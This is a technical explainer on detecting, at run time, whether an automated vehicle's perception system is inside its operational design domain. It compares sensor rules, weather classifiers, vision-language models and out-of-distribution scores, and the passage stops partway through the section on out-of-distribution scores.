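# Detecting the operating domain of a deep-learning perception system at run time, and how this differs from out-of-distribution detection

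## What is an operating domain, and why must a perception system know which one it is in?

Domain detection means determining, while a machine is running, what conditions it is operating in and whether it was designed for them. This matters most for machines that rely on a perception network, a neural network that turns sensor data into a description of the scene. Suppose a car has a camera and a network that finds pedestrians, and a regulator has approved the pair for clear daylight. The car then drives into fog. No component has failed and the network keeps producing output, but nobody has shown that the output is reliable in fog. The car's *operating domain*, the conditions it is in at that moment, is now outside its *operational design domain* (ODD), the written list of conditions for which engineers designed the system and a regulator approved it.

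Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection instead measures how much the current image differs from the network's training images. In the fog bank, both methods might raise an alarm, domain detection because the approval does not cover fog and OOD detection because few or none of the training images looked like this one. The methods can also disagree, because a developer can collect fog images for training without obtaining approval for fog, and a regulator can approve light rain for a network whose training data contain very little of it.

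### What accuracy on test images is worth

A camera image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel. The network passes these through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions and returns a list of boxes, each with a label ("pedestrian", "cyclist") and a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the output matches boxes that people have drawn on example images, so no engineer writes the rule that turns pixels into boxes. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) stress in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that designers mostly did not choose the network's features and cannot interpret them. The number of possible images is also effectively infinite, so no one can check the network on every one.

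Developers estimate a trained network's accuracy by running it on labelled images held back from training and counting the errors. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the leading results of the time as close to 91% of images classified correctly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and a mean average precision of about 63% for object detection on COCO, a set of everyday scenes. In both cases the test images supposedly follow the same distribution as the training images, so the figures estimate performance only on further images drawn in the same way. If a pedestrian detector's ten thousand test images all show clear days, its measured accuracy doesn't show whether it will perform as well in fog or much worse.

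The network's own scores sometimes drop when the image becomes hard, but not dependably. Ferreira and colleagues count overconfidence among the basic obstacles to using such networks safely, since a network can give a wrong answer a high score. According to Abrecht and colleagues, scores typically match actual error rates poorly, and the match gets worse on data unlike the training data. If the detector misses a pedestrian altogether, it produces no box, so there is no score to inspect.

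Safety engineers call the fog a *triggering condition*, meaning a circumstance that activates a weakness already present in a component. The term is from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise although nothing is broken. Here the weakness is the detector's dependence on the contrast of clear images. In the fog bank, the detector misses a pedestrian and the car does not brake. A wrong output does not always make the vehicle do something dangerous. Abrecht and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for a different sign that also orders drivers to stop, so the car stops anyway.

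Triggering conditions depend on the component. Fog that blinds a camera hardly affects a radar, so a list of bad weather alone is not enough to identify triggering conditions. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) uses the similar term "trigger conditions" for features of the environment, such as signs that have become hard to read, and explicitly distinguishes this from the system-dependent sense in ISO 21448.

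### How standards write the conditions down

The usual definition of the ODD comes from J3016, SAE International's standard on the levels of driving automation. The 2021 edition, which Abrecht and colleagues quote, defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD*, which has the same definition, gives the example of a vehicle that may operate only within a set area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Because the definition applies to single features, one car can have several ODDs. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* mentions a motorway function for four-lane divided roads in dry conditions only, and the same car could also have a parking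 function that works in rain.

J3016 also requires a person or the system to carry out a fallback when a vehicle leaves its ODD. At Level 3, where a person stands ready to take over, the system alerts that person to intervene and can keep driving for at least several seconds, according to SAE International (2021). At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, without help. Neither response can begin until the system has detected the exit. Safety guidance from the University of York therefore includes a separate claim that the vehicle detects when its defined conditions no longer hold and then achieves a safe state. The US investigation of Tesla is examining whether a deployed system detected poor visibility in time.

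In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted the SAE definition to machine learning in a concept paper that gives early, non-binding guidance. An *operational domain* covers a whole system, such as a landing aid, while the ODD refines that domain for the machine-learning component inside the system. The ODD can include parameters not usually considered operating conditions, such as the camera's brightness and contrast or the blur caused by vibration. Its limits may also be narrower than the system's. For example, the network may have stricter weather limits than the landing aid. EASA asks for a distribution for the parameters as well as a range, so "visibility from 1 to 10 km" is incomplete without a statement of how often each value should occur. This makes EASA's ODD closer than SAE's to a description of training data. Even so, the agency asks applicants to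 write requirements for both monitoring the ODD and detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and lists the two separately.

There is less agreement on how to fill in such a definition. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Pai and Escorihuela (2023) start from the data that an aircraft function uses. They contrast this with road vehicles, where engineers start from scenarios. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner and Christensen (2026) complain that developers have no further guidance on these concepts and propose tables in a fixed format.

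For road vehicles, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), standard 34503, provides a taxonomy of the attributes used in an ODD, grouped under scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery includes zones, road types, lanes, signs, surfaces and junctions. Environmental conditions are air temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, particulates (such as fog and dust), illumination and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. An ODD combines these attributes in statements that include a condition, exclude it, or permit it only if some other condition holds. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, adopts SAE's definition and refers readers to PAS 1883, a British specification for ODDs. Ünal and colleagues combined part of the ISO taxonomy with concepts from their own development work and arrived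 at a list of 232, of which only 12 concern weather.

A camera can show some of these conditions and not others, so domain detection is only partly a problem of computer vision:

| Condition | In a single camera image? | Other source |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, fog, darkness, glare | Usually visible, though hard to put a number on | Rain sensor, light sensor, lidar |
| Lane markings, junction type | Visible unless dirt, snow or traffic hides them | Map |
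| Own speed | No | Wheel sensors |
| Position inside the permitted area | Seldom | Satellite positioning with a map |
| Air temperature, wind | At most indirectly | Thermometer, weather service |
| Connectivity | No | The vehicle's radio link |

A monitor would have to measure what ISO calls the "current operational domain", the set of conditions present in the immediate vicinity of the system. But the standard does not cover requirements for monitoring these conditions. A manufacturer can follow it exactly when specifying "no fog" and still have to work out, without its guidance, how the car will recognise fog.

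### Conditions, images and the permitted set

A little notation makes the relation between these things easier to keep straight. Let *w* stand for the conditions at one moment, written as a list of values: illumination, visibility, rainfall, speed, position and so on. The ODD is a set *D* of permitted lists. For the pedestrian detector it might be, with invented numbers,

The operating domain *D* is the set of operating conditions *w* in which illumination is at least 1,000 lux, visibility is at least 300 m, and speed is at most 80 km/h, or 50 km/h in rain.

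The last clause makes one limit depend on the value of another parameter, which EASA explicitly allows for.

Let *x* be an image that the camera produces under conditions *w*. Streets and people vary even under the same conditions, so *w* determines only a probability distribution *p*(*x* | *w*) over images. The network is a function *f* with output *f*(*x*), and *y* is the correct answer. Let *z* be the readings of all other sensors. A domain detector *g* computes an estimate *ŵ* = *g*(*x*, *z*) and accepts the situation if *ŵ* lies in the operating domain *D*. The true domain exit is the moment when *w* leaves *D*, but the detector's decision depends on *ŵ*, so a small estimation error near the boundary of *D* can reverse it. An OOD detector computes a score *s*(*x*) and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold, which requires neither *w* nor *D*.

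People describe *D* in words about the world, but *f* receives pixels. Abrecht and colleagues treat these as two distributions on different levels, a semantic one over weather, roads and traffic participants, and one over sensor data that depends on it. Terms on the semantic level have no exact translation into pixels. "Light rain" covers streaks in the air, drops on the lens and reflections on asphalt, in more combinations than anyone could list. Abrecht and colleagues consider a detailed specification at the pixel level impossible. An ODD is therefore always coarse and will leave out things that matter to the network. Low sun on a wet road just after a shower satisfies every clause of the set *D* above, although the glare may hide a person completely. EASA uses the term "novelty" for such data, which lie within the ODD as written but would lie outside it if engineers had thought of one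 more parameter. A domain detector that measured every listed parameter without error would still classify this scene as inside the ODD.

Conversely, pixels can change while every listed condition stays the same, as when a workshop fits a different camera, a software update alters the image processing, or the sensor ages. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) accordingly represent the ODD and what the model has learned as separate regions. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the ODD, while a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside it but may lie outside what the model has learned.

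### Covariate shift and semantic shift

OOD researchers distinguish two ways in which inputs can differ from the training data. One is *covariate shift*, in which the appearance of the inputs changes but the kinds of object stay the same, as when a network trained on daytime images runs at night. Hodge and colleagues define it formally as a change in the input distribution *p*(*x*) that leaves *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label for a given input, unchanged. The causes they list include faulty sensors and more rain or fog than the designers anticipated. Dense fog fits this definition only loosely because it can also change *p*(*y* | *x*). A uniformly grey image almost never hides a pedestrian in clear-weather data, but it may well hide one in fog. Researchers still normally use the term for changes in weather and light.

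A *semantic shift* occurs when the system encounters kinds of object that were not in its training data. If a network's fixed list of classes does not include dogs, every label it can give a dog crossing the road is wrong, even in good light. A detector of rain and darkness will miss this shift, because the dog changes neither. Usage varies, but Ferreira and colleagues call the unknown dog a "novelty" (in a different sense from EASA's) and keep "semantic shift" for known objects with unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained on summer data.

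### How researchers score a monitor

A monitor is a component that runs beside the network and accepts or rejects the network's inputs or outputs. Suppose a monitor runs on 1,000 images, of which 100 show fog and should be rejected. It rejects 120 images, 90 foggy and 30 clear.

- A *true alarm* is the rejection of an image that deserves it. There are 90.
- A *false alarm* is the rejection of an acceptable image. There are 30.
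- *Recall* is the share of deserving images that set off an alarm: 90 of 100, or 90%. The other ten slip through.
- *Precision* is the share of alarms that are true: 90 of 120, or 75%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable images that the monitor rejects: 30 of 900, or 3.3%.
- *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to monitors that give a score. It is the probability that a random foggy image scores higher than a random clear one. At 0.9, nine in ten such pairs come out in the right order, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.
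- The *false-positive rate at 95% recall* fixes the threshold so that the monitor catches 95 of the 100 foggy images. If it then also rejects 180 of the 900 clear ones, the value is 20%.

Precision depends heavily on how common fog is. If only 10 of the 1,000 images were foggy, the same monitor with the same recall and false-positive rate would give about 9 true alarms and 33 false ones, and its precision would fall from 75% to 21%. A test set with a lot of fog therefore overstates the precision a monitor would have in a mostly sunny region. Many OOD papers count the *normal* images as the positive class, so their false-positive rate at 95% recall is the share of abnormal images the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of the normal ones, which is not comparable with the 20% above.

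Each of these numbers also depends on which images the monitor is supposed to flag. Different kinds of monitor flag images from outside the ODD, images unlike the training data, and images on which the network gives a wrong answer. Ferreira and colleagues want researchers to judge monitors by how well they catch wrong answers, because some unusual images are harmless and the network fails on some ordinary ones. A monitor that separates fog from clear air with an AUROC of 0.99 may still be mediocre at predicting which pedestrians the detector will miss.

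## How can a system recognise light, rain and fog from its sensors?

A domain detector must compute an estimate *ŵ* of the current conditions from the camera image *x* and the other sensor readings *z*. Engineers can specify by hand how some conditions relate to the readings, so detecting those conditions needs no training data. For other conditions, a network has to learn the relation, sometimes from hundreds of thousands of labelled images. Since about 2024, researchers have also tried large general-purpose models that answer questions about an image in plain language.

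### Sensors and fixed limits

Many cars have a rain sensor behind the windscreen, with an infrared lamp and a light detector. Dry glass reflects most of the lamp's light back to the detector, but drops on the glass let some of it escape, so the detector measures less light as the glass gets wetter. The monitor compares this measurement with a limit in the ODD, as it does with those from the light sensor and satellite positioning. An engineer can check the rule by reading it.

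A clock and a position are enough to predict darkness. The height *h* of the sun above the horizon depends on the latitude *φ*, the sun's declination *δ* (which changes with the date) and the hour angle *H*, which is 15° for every hour after solar noon:

sin *h* = sin *φ* sin *δ* + cos *φ* cos *δ* cos *H*

At London's latitude, at four in the afternoon by solar time, the sun is about 37° above the horizon on 21 June and 1° below it on 21 December. The formula for the sun's elevation does not account for tunnels or thunderclouds, so the system still needs a light sensor or a check on image brightness.

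Rules like these suit a whole vehicle or aircraft better than the network inside it. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), engineers can state operating conditions for the whole system as constraints on position, speed or external weather. But a pedestrian detector depends on how clearly a person 80 m away appears in the camera image, and a rain sensor measures only the water on one patch of glass. Fog may hide that person completely while leaving the glass dry.

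Lidar and radar sense further ahead, and weather affects both. A lidar sends out laser pulses and calculates distances from the time each echo takes to return. *Fog-FWL* (2026), which presents a dataset of complete returning light signals, finds that the conventional method of keeping only the peaks discards most object echoes in dense fog. Rain also adds echoes. *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025), a laser paper that touches on lidar, notes that a lidar can report raindrops as objects, and does so more often in heavier rain. A monitor could therefore infer the weather from missing echoes on the road and extra echoes in the air. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) cites an earlier weather classifier that used an automotive lidar's detections on asphalt and in the atmosphere. The paper itself estimates how reliable the lidar is in dust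 or similar obscurants, so that radar can take over locating the vehicle.

Radar is useful in bad weather because weather affects its signal relatively little, which also makes it a poor weather sensor. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes 4D radar, which measures velocity as well as three-dimensional position, as robust in rain, snow and fog that significantly degrade lidar and cameras. Rain affects it most, because raindrops are often about as large as the radar's wavelength. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) reproduces a model in which the received power in decibels contains the term −40 log₁₀ *r* for an object at distance *r*, and rain adds −8.686 *γr*, where *γ* is an attenuation coefficient. If the rain term is 0.02 decibels per metre, an object at 100 m returns a signal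 2 decibels weaker than in dry air, whereas moving the same object from 50 m to 100 m in dry air weakens the signal by 12 decibels. Since *γ* also depends on the radar's frequency and the mix of drop sizes, even a good measurement of it would not be enough to determine the rainfall rate.

### Classifiers trained on images

A camera classifier consists of a trunk, which turns the image into a list of features, and a head, which turns the features into one raw number *a* per class. The softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

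*p*ₖ = exp(*a*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ)

A classifier whose class probabilities sum to one works for classes that exclude each other. If "night" and "rain" are in the same list, a higher probability for one lowers the other, so a rainy night can never score high on both. Such overlaps are common. In the photograph collection of *A CNN-RNN Architecture for Multi-Label Weather Recognition* (2019), 5,763 of 10,000 images have more than one weather label. *Weather and Light Level Classification for Autonomous Driving* (2021) therefore treats weather and light as a multi-label problem, in which one image can have several correct labels. It also describes an earlier solution, WeatherNet, which ran four separate networks: one for day, dusk and night, one for glare, one for rain and snow, and one for fog.

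Sharing one trunk among several heads takes less computation. *Multi-label Scene Classification for Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses seven heads with 24 classes in total. Each head has its own softmax, so "night" is an alternative only to "daytime" and "dawn/dusk", and "raining" only to the other kinds of weather. Fog and rain still share a head, so the network can't report both at once.

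During training, the loss measures how wrong the network's output is. It is usually cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct class. Li and colleagues also use focal loss, −(1 − *p*)^*γ* log *p*, with *γ* = 1 (a setting of the loss, unrelated to radar). With cross-entropy, an easy image with *p* = 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 and a hard one with *p* = 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, about 15 times as much. With focal loss, the values are 0.0105 and 1.29, a ratio of about 122, so hard images have far more influence on the network's weights. Developers can also multiply the loss for rare classes by a larger factor. This helps the network learn those classes but also raises the probabilities it assigns to them, so the alarm threshold then has to be set on data with a realistic mix of weather.

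Rare combinations of conditions are a harder problem than rare classes. Images of night and images of rain are each easy to collect, but few datasets have labels for both. Li and colleagues first train a network on seven datasets in turn, 31,835 images in all, each labelled for a single attribute. A second copy of the network keeps a running average of the weights so that learning about weather, for example, does not erase what the network learned about intersections. The researchers then select up to 200 images at a time for labelling on all seven attributes, choosing those most similar to the images in a fully labelled test set. Performance rose by 56.1% over a network pretrained only on general photographs, with 31.3 points from the first stage and 24.8 from the second.

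Li and colleagues left the weather label out of the loss for night images in which their annotators could not identify the weather. This kept guesses out of the training, but it also meant that the network was trained less on dark, wet scenes than on any other kind.

Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026) detect more conditions in *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection*. Their networks output twelve attributes with 53 classes, including visibility, glare, road spray, wet ground and water on the windscreen, with a separate class for "fog and rain". The method is based on the idea that weather changes the style of an image more than its content. It represents style with the Gram matrix, a technique borrowed from software that repaints photographs in the style of a painter. If *X* holds the strength of each feature at each of *S* positions in the image,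 the matrix is *G* = *XX*ᵀ/*S*. An entry of *G* is large when two features tend to occur at the same positions. The matrix doesn't record where those positions are, so a bank of fog in one corner is hard to tell from thin haze everywhere. Computing a separate matrix for each patch of the image partly restores this information.

Ouattara and colleagues measure performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the attributes. Patch-wise matrices raised a small network's score from 0.979 to 0.985, but a single matrix for the whole image lowered a larger network's score from 0.990 to 0.964. Removing the deep layers of a standard network, which respond to whole objects, helped much more, raising its score from 0.90 to 0.99. The patch-wise network processed 25 frames per second with all twelve heads running on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card.

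The scores near 0.99 are too optimistic for a new road. All 227 source videos contributed frames to both the training and the test set, so the network was tested on streets it had been trained on, often in the same weather. On outside datasets, where the only classes were sun, rain, snow and fog, Ouattara and colleagues claim F1 scores above 78%. A manufacturer should expect scores closer to 78% when the car leaves the streets in its training data.

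### A rainy night, from image to verdict

Suppose a motorway function is allowed to operate at night or in rain, but not in both at once, and the car is driving on a rainy night. All the numbers below are invented.

A single-label classifier with the classes clear, night, rain, fog and snow gives "night" 0.58 and "rain" 0.36, so it returns "night". Because the ODD permits night, the monitor wrongly accepts the situation.

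A classifier with two heads gives these outputs for the same frame:

| Head | Probabilities | Top class |
|---|---|---|
| Light | day 0.02, dusk 0.13, night 0.85 | night |
| Precipitation | none 0.35, rain 0.60, snow 0.05 | rain |

The rule now receives both labels and rejects the situation. A moment later the wiper clears the glass, and the precipitation head outputs 0.55 for "none", 0.40 for "rain" and 0.05 for "snow". The top class is now "none", so the monitor would accept the situation again, although the rain has not changed.

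Taking the top class treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If *P* is the probability that the conditions are forbidden, accepting has an expected cost of *P* times the cost of a missed exit, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) times the cost of a false alarm. Rejecting is cheaper when

*P* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed exit)

If a missed exit is four times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.2.

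The monitor still needs *P*, the probability of night and rain together, but the two heads give only the probability of each. Multiplying them gives 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34, but this assumes that rain and darkness are independent once the image is known. Without that assumption, *P* can lie between 0.85 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.25 and 0.40, the smaller of the two values. The whole range is above 0.2, so the monitor rejects the frame whether or not the two are independent.

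The reasoning depends on calibrated probabilities, meaning that it should be raining in about 40% of the frames for which the network outputs 0.40 for rain. If the network regularly outputs 0.10 for rain that is barely visible at night, *P* cannot exceed 0.10 and the monitor accepts.

### Measuring visibility and rain

If an ODD requires at least 300 m of visibility, the detector must estimate visibility in metres, because a label such as "poor visibility" does not distinguish 280 m from 320 m.

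A system can estimate visibility in fog from a camera image because fog reduces contrast in a predictable way. In the textbook model of daytime fog, the contrast of an object falls with its distance *d* as *C*(*d*) = *C*₀ exp(−*kd*). The meteorological visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about 3/*k*. If two identical lane markings lie 50 m and 100 m ahead, and the further one has 60% of the contrast of the nearer, then *k* is about 0.0102 per metre and the visibility is 293 m, just below the limit. If the camera measured 62% instead, the estimate would be 313 m, just above the limit. Dirt on one of the markings would change the measured percentage by more than this difference of two points.

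*Near real-time map building with multi-class image set labelling and classification* (2020) reports that earlier researchers computed visibility distance from a single daytime image of road and sky. At night they needed a different method, which relied on traffic lights or street lamps in the image. Both methods are poorly suited to an unlit country road at night.

The best results for rain come from fixed cameras. A two-stage method by Zheng, reviewed by Ouattara and colleagues, estimated rainfall from 120 hours of surveillance video with a mean error of 0.89 mm per hour, at 4.8 frames per second. An error of that size hardly matters in a downpour, but it would make it hard to tell whether rain had passed a limit of 2 mm per hour. Estimating rain from a moving car is harder because the car drives into the drops, so the amount of rain hitting the camera depends on speed as well as weather.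 Carvalho, also covered in the review, modelled this effect and checked the model in a wind tunnel and on the road. Such methods are hard to compare because few datasets pair images with rain-gauge measurements.

A US patent application, *Deep Learning Based Operational Domain Verification Using Camera-Based Inputs for Autonomous Systems* (2023), shows how engineers might put these estimates to use. It describes one network with a shared trunk and separate heads for illumination, road surface, type of scene (such as a tunnel or roadworks) and "camera blindness", meaning the part of the image that something blocks or blurs. The network also estimates visibility distance, the furthest distance at which the camera can make out objects. It can output a number of metres or choose one of five ranges, and each range unlocks certain driving functions:

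| Visibility | Range | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 10–100 m | Low-speed safety functions, for example below 25 km/h |
| Low | 10–100 m | The same, and assisted parking |
| Medium | 100–1,000 m | Driver assistance up to Level 2 |
| High | 1,000–4,000 m | Also automated parking at Levels 3 and 4 |
| Clear | over 4,000 m | Also automated motorway driving at Level 3 |

The first two rows of the table have the same range in the application, so a manufacturer would have to decide where one ends and the other begins. The table is still a graded ODD rule, because as visibility falls the automation loses functions one after another instead of switching off all at once. To create training labels, a person can mark an object that is still visible and a computer can calculate its distance.

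Further processing combines the outputs with fixed weights. Camera blindness may have the largest weight, because weather estimates are unreliable when mud covers the lens. The network distinguishes causes of blindness such as rain, glare, mud and a broken lens. The patent application also describes averaging over successive frames, so that one odd image does not change the result. In the rainy-night example, averaging would have kept the estimate stable just after the wiper passed, but it would also slow the reaction when rain begins. The application describes a design, which is not evidence that the design is accurate.

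NVIDIA has put one of these functions into a product. Its ClearSightNet, which Bajpayee describes on the company's developer blog, outputs the fraction of the image that is blocked or hard to see through. It takes 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per frame on NVIDIA's Xavier computer. A car can use this fraction to prevent the automation from engaging or to tell the driver to clean the lens.

### A distribution over possible weather

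Estimating a single value for each weather setting can be misleading when quite different conditions produce nearly the same image. In *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization*, Halin, Piérard and colleagues (2024) show two simulated images that look almost identical although their weather settings are very different. A network trained to predict one value per setting will tend towards the average of the two, but when they rendered the scene with the average settings, the image looked like neither original. Their method instead predicts how probable each combination of settings is, given the image.

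1. They generate 635,000 images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with weather settings drawn at random from the full range. They also vary the map, the vehicle and the traffic.
2. They choose six settings to predict: cloudiness, fog density, precipitation, wind, water lying on the ground and the height of the sun. Together these form the vector *w*.
3. An existing image network, whose weights they leave unchanged, turns each image *x* into features. They try three such networks.
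4. A second network, a *normalizing flow*, learns the distribution of *w* for given features. It starts from a simple bell-shaped distribution and learns how to stretch and bend it.
5. For a new image, they either read off the probability density of any weather *w* or draw random samples of *w* that fit the image.

The fourth step rests on a formula for changing variables. Let *T*ₓ be a reversible function, adjustable by training and dependent on the image, that maps a weather vector to a point under the bell curve *N*. The predicted density is

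*q*(*w* | *x*) = *N*(*T*ₓ(*w*)) · |det ∂*T*ₓ(*w*)/∂*w*|

The determinant measures how much *T*ₓ stretches or squeezes space around *w*, and multiplying by it keeps the total probability at 1. Halin and colleagues build their flow's *T*ₓ from splines, which are smooth curves joined at fixed points and can bend a single peak into several. Training raises the average of log *q*(*w* | *x*) over the simulated pairs of weather and image. If two kinds of weather give the same image, this average is highest when the flow places a peak at each.

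To compare such an output with the permitted set *D*, a monitor can draw 1,000 samples of *w* and count how many lie inside *D*. If 930 do, the estimated probability of being outside is 0.07, which is below the threshold of 0.2 from the rainy-night example, so the monitor accepts. Each sample is a complete combination of conditions, so the monitor can estimate the probability of both conditions occurring together, which the two separate heads do not provide. Halin and colleagues do not run this test, which would first require converting the simulator's fog density from a percentage into the metres used in an ODD.

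The predicted distributions were wide, and when Halin and colleagues fed samples from them back into the simulator, most of the new images closely resembled the original. The width therefore reflects real ambiguity in the camera image. But all nine models they trained were overconfident. A region that should contain the true weather in 95% of cases contained it less often, and the best-calibrated model was trained on only 50,000 images. In a monitor, overconfidence pushes the estimated probability of being outside *D* towards 0 or 1, so a threshold based on the relative harm of different errors does not give the intended protection.

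Halin and colleagues also characterise whole stretches of driving. They average the distributions of many images, optionally giving recent ones more weight, to obtain the range of weather over that period. They then test whether this range is a mixture of source domains, which are sets of conditions in which the system has already been shown to be safe. The method finds the non-negative weights *λ*₁, *λ*₂, *λ*₃, summing to 1, that bring the mixture of the source distributions as close as possible to the current one. If a large gap remains, the system is outside its ODD. In 330 trials with three source domains, the method recovered the true weights almost exactly when every image came from those domains, and the size of the gap could be used to detect images from elsewhere. The trials used one fixed set of weights and only 21 to 27 images per source domain.

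Under this definition of an ODD, safety records in fog without rain and in rain without fog do not cover fog and rain together, because even combined they contain no moment with both.

All the data in these experiments comes from one simulator, CARLA, which simulates rain without the effects of a dirty windscreen or a worn wiper. The experiments use simulation because data from real cars rarely includes a true value for each weather setting.

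### Asking a model in words

A vision-language model is a network trained on a very large number of images paired with text, and it can answer questions about a new image. The model needs no set of labelled fog images, and adding a condition to the ODD means adding a sentence to the prompt. In *ContextVLM*, Sural, Naren and Rajkumar (2024) compared LLaVA, which has 13 billion parameters, with ViLT, which has 87 million, on 24 yes-or-no questions about conditions such as rain, twilight, tunnels and roadworks.

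The smaller model did better on 1,467 hand-labelled images, with an accuracy of 93.0%, a precision of 83.6% and a recall of 91.3%. Together, these figures imply that the right answer was "yes" in only about 26% of cases. The accuracy is therefore less impressive than it looks, since a program that always answered "no" would have reached 74%. After further training on a few hundred examples, accuracy rose above 95% on the overall dataset. However, vision-language models had supplied most of the labels there, and a label counted only if every model was more than 90% confident, which is more likely in clear cases.

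ViLT was also much faster. On a small graphics card in the test car, it took 10.5 milliseconds per question, so it could answer all 24 questions about four times a second. LLaVA, on a laptop graphics card, took 27 seconds to answer them once, even when it received them all together.

Sural and colleagues then tested ViLT on 1,000 images for each of four kinds of weather and light. On sunny days, it answered every question about weather and light correctly. On nights with rain or snow, it always answered the questions about day and night correctly, but it got the rain question right in only 69.1% of images and the snow question in 76.4%. Its "yes" answers on rain had an average confidence of 0.92, so a monitor that relied on these values would often be wrong about rain in conditions like those of the rainy night above. In daylight snow, about a quarter of its answers on rain were wrong.

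In 2026, Ünal and colleagues tested newer models on a much longer list of 232 concepts. They collected ten images for each and counted how often a model named the intended concept. They tried nine ways of prompting GPT-4o, several of which split the list among five "experts", or separate prompts for signs, road markings, scenery, weather and trigger conditions.

| Way of asking | Text tokens per image | Recall |
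|---|---|---|
| Five experts, each with step-by-step instructions | 24,460 | 0.73 |
| The same in sequence, each building on earlier answers | 25,980 | 0.68 |
| Five experts with clearer names for the concepts | 12,258 | 0.65 |
| Five experts | 2,117 | 0.59 |
| The whole sequence in one prompt | 23,600 | 0.59 |
| Five experts with a shortlist from a database | 1,512 | 0.53 |
| One flat list of all concepts | 1,371 | 0.40 |
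| A second query to re-check the first answer | 2,793 | 0.36 |
| Type of street first, then concepts that fit it | 372 | 0.22 |

Such models process text as word fragments called tokens. The image uses additional tokens, and these are used five times when there are five experts. The best weather prompt tells the model to first look for precipitation or reduced visibility, then identify the main phenomenon from visible signs, grade it as light, moderate or heavy, and separate kinds of ice by size and shape. The worst results come from prompts in which an early answer limits the later ones. If the model gets the type of street wrong, the correct concept may no longer be among the choices.

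With the best prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same recall over all concepts, 0.72 and 0.73, ahead of Llama 4 Maverick with 0.67 and Molmo-72B with 0.45. On the 120 weather images, Maverick scored highest with 0.77, followed by GPT-4o with 0.72, Gemini with 0.69 and Molmo with 0.32. Maverick's lead over GPT-4o amounts to only six images and could easily be chance, but Molmo's much larger deficit is unlikely to be.

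These results are limited evidence of how the models would perform in a car. Each image has a label only for its most prominent concept, although a rainy street also contains road markings and buildings. Ünal and colleagues therefore could not count false alarms, which matter because an unnecessary fallback in dense traffic is itself a hazard. For this test they report only recall, which a model can raise by naming more concepts. They did measure precision on a second dataset, Mapillary Vistas, where GPT-4o reached 0.82, but that test covered common objects such as roads and standard signs. Most of the 2,320 pictures in the first test show daytime scenes chosen to depict their concept unambiguously, so they include few rainy nights like the one ViLT failed on. Newer models than the four tested might also do better on the same images.

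Ünal and colleagues consider a recall of 0.73 insufficient for a model used as the only on-board ODD sensor, because missing a condition could let the automation start where it is unsafe. The best prompt would also be expensive to run, since it consumes 88 million text tokens per hour of driving at one image per second. They recommend the models for work away from the road, such as checking a planned route against the ODD, where a person can catch mistakes.

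## How does an out-of-distribution score work, and does it react to bad weather?

The detectors described so far recognise only conditions listed in advance. A classifier with heads for rain and darkness has no output for smoke from a burning field, and a vision-language model checks only for the conditions named in its prompt. Out-of-distribution detection needs no such list because it compares a new image with a collection of normal ones, usually the perception network's training data. Fog, smoke and a cow on the motorway can all trigger the same alarm, which does not identify the cause.

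### A score and a threshold

Nearly every method reduces the image to a single score *s*(*x*) and compares it with a threshold *τ*. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a statistical test on one sample. The null hypothesis is that the image comes from the training distribution, and the alternative is that it comes from some other, unspecified distribution.

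Developers can set *τ* without any foggy images. They compute the score for, say, 1,000 normal images held back from training and choose a value that only 50 of them exceed. About 5% of later normal images will then set off a false alarm. At ten frames per second, that is about one false alarm every two seconds, so a car would need a much higher threshold or a rule that combines successive frames.

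This procedure sets only the false-alarm rate. The share of foggy images that score above *τ* depends on how far fog moves the score, which developers can learn only by testing with fog. The threshold also depends on which images are in the normal collection. If some show drizzle, their scores help to set *τ*, and the monitor will tend to accept drizzle later.

### Scores from the network's output

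The cheapest scores reuse numbers that the perception network computes anyway. These include the raw class numbers *a*ₖ, called logits, and the softmax probabilities computed from them. One of the earliest scores, from 2016, is one minus the highest of these probabilities. The idea is that a network should be less sure of its answer when an image is unfamiliar. The energy score, from 2020, skips the conversion into probabilities:

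*E*(*x*) = −log Σₖ exp(*a*ₖ)

Large logits make the energy strongly negative, so the image counts as normal. If all the logits are small, the network has detected little evidence for any class, and the energy rises.

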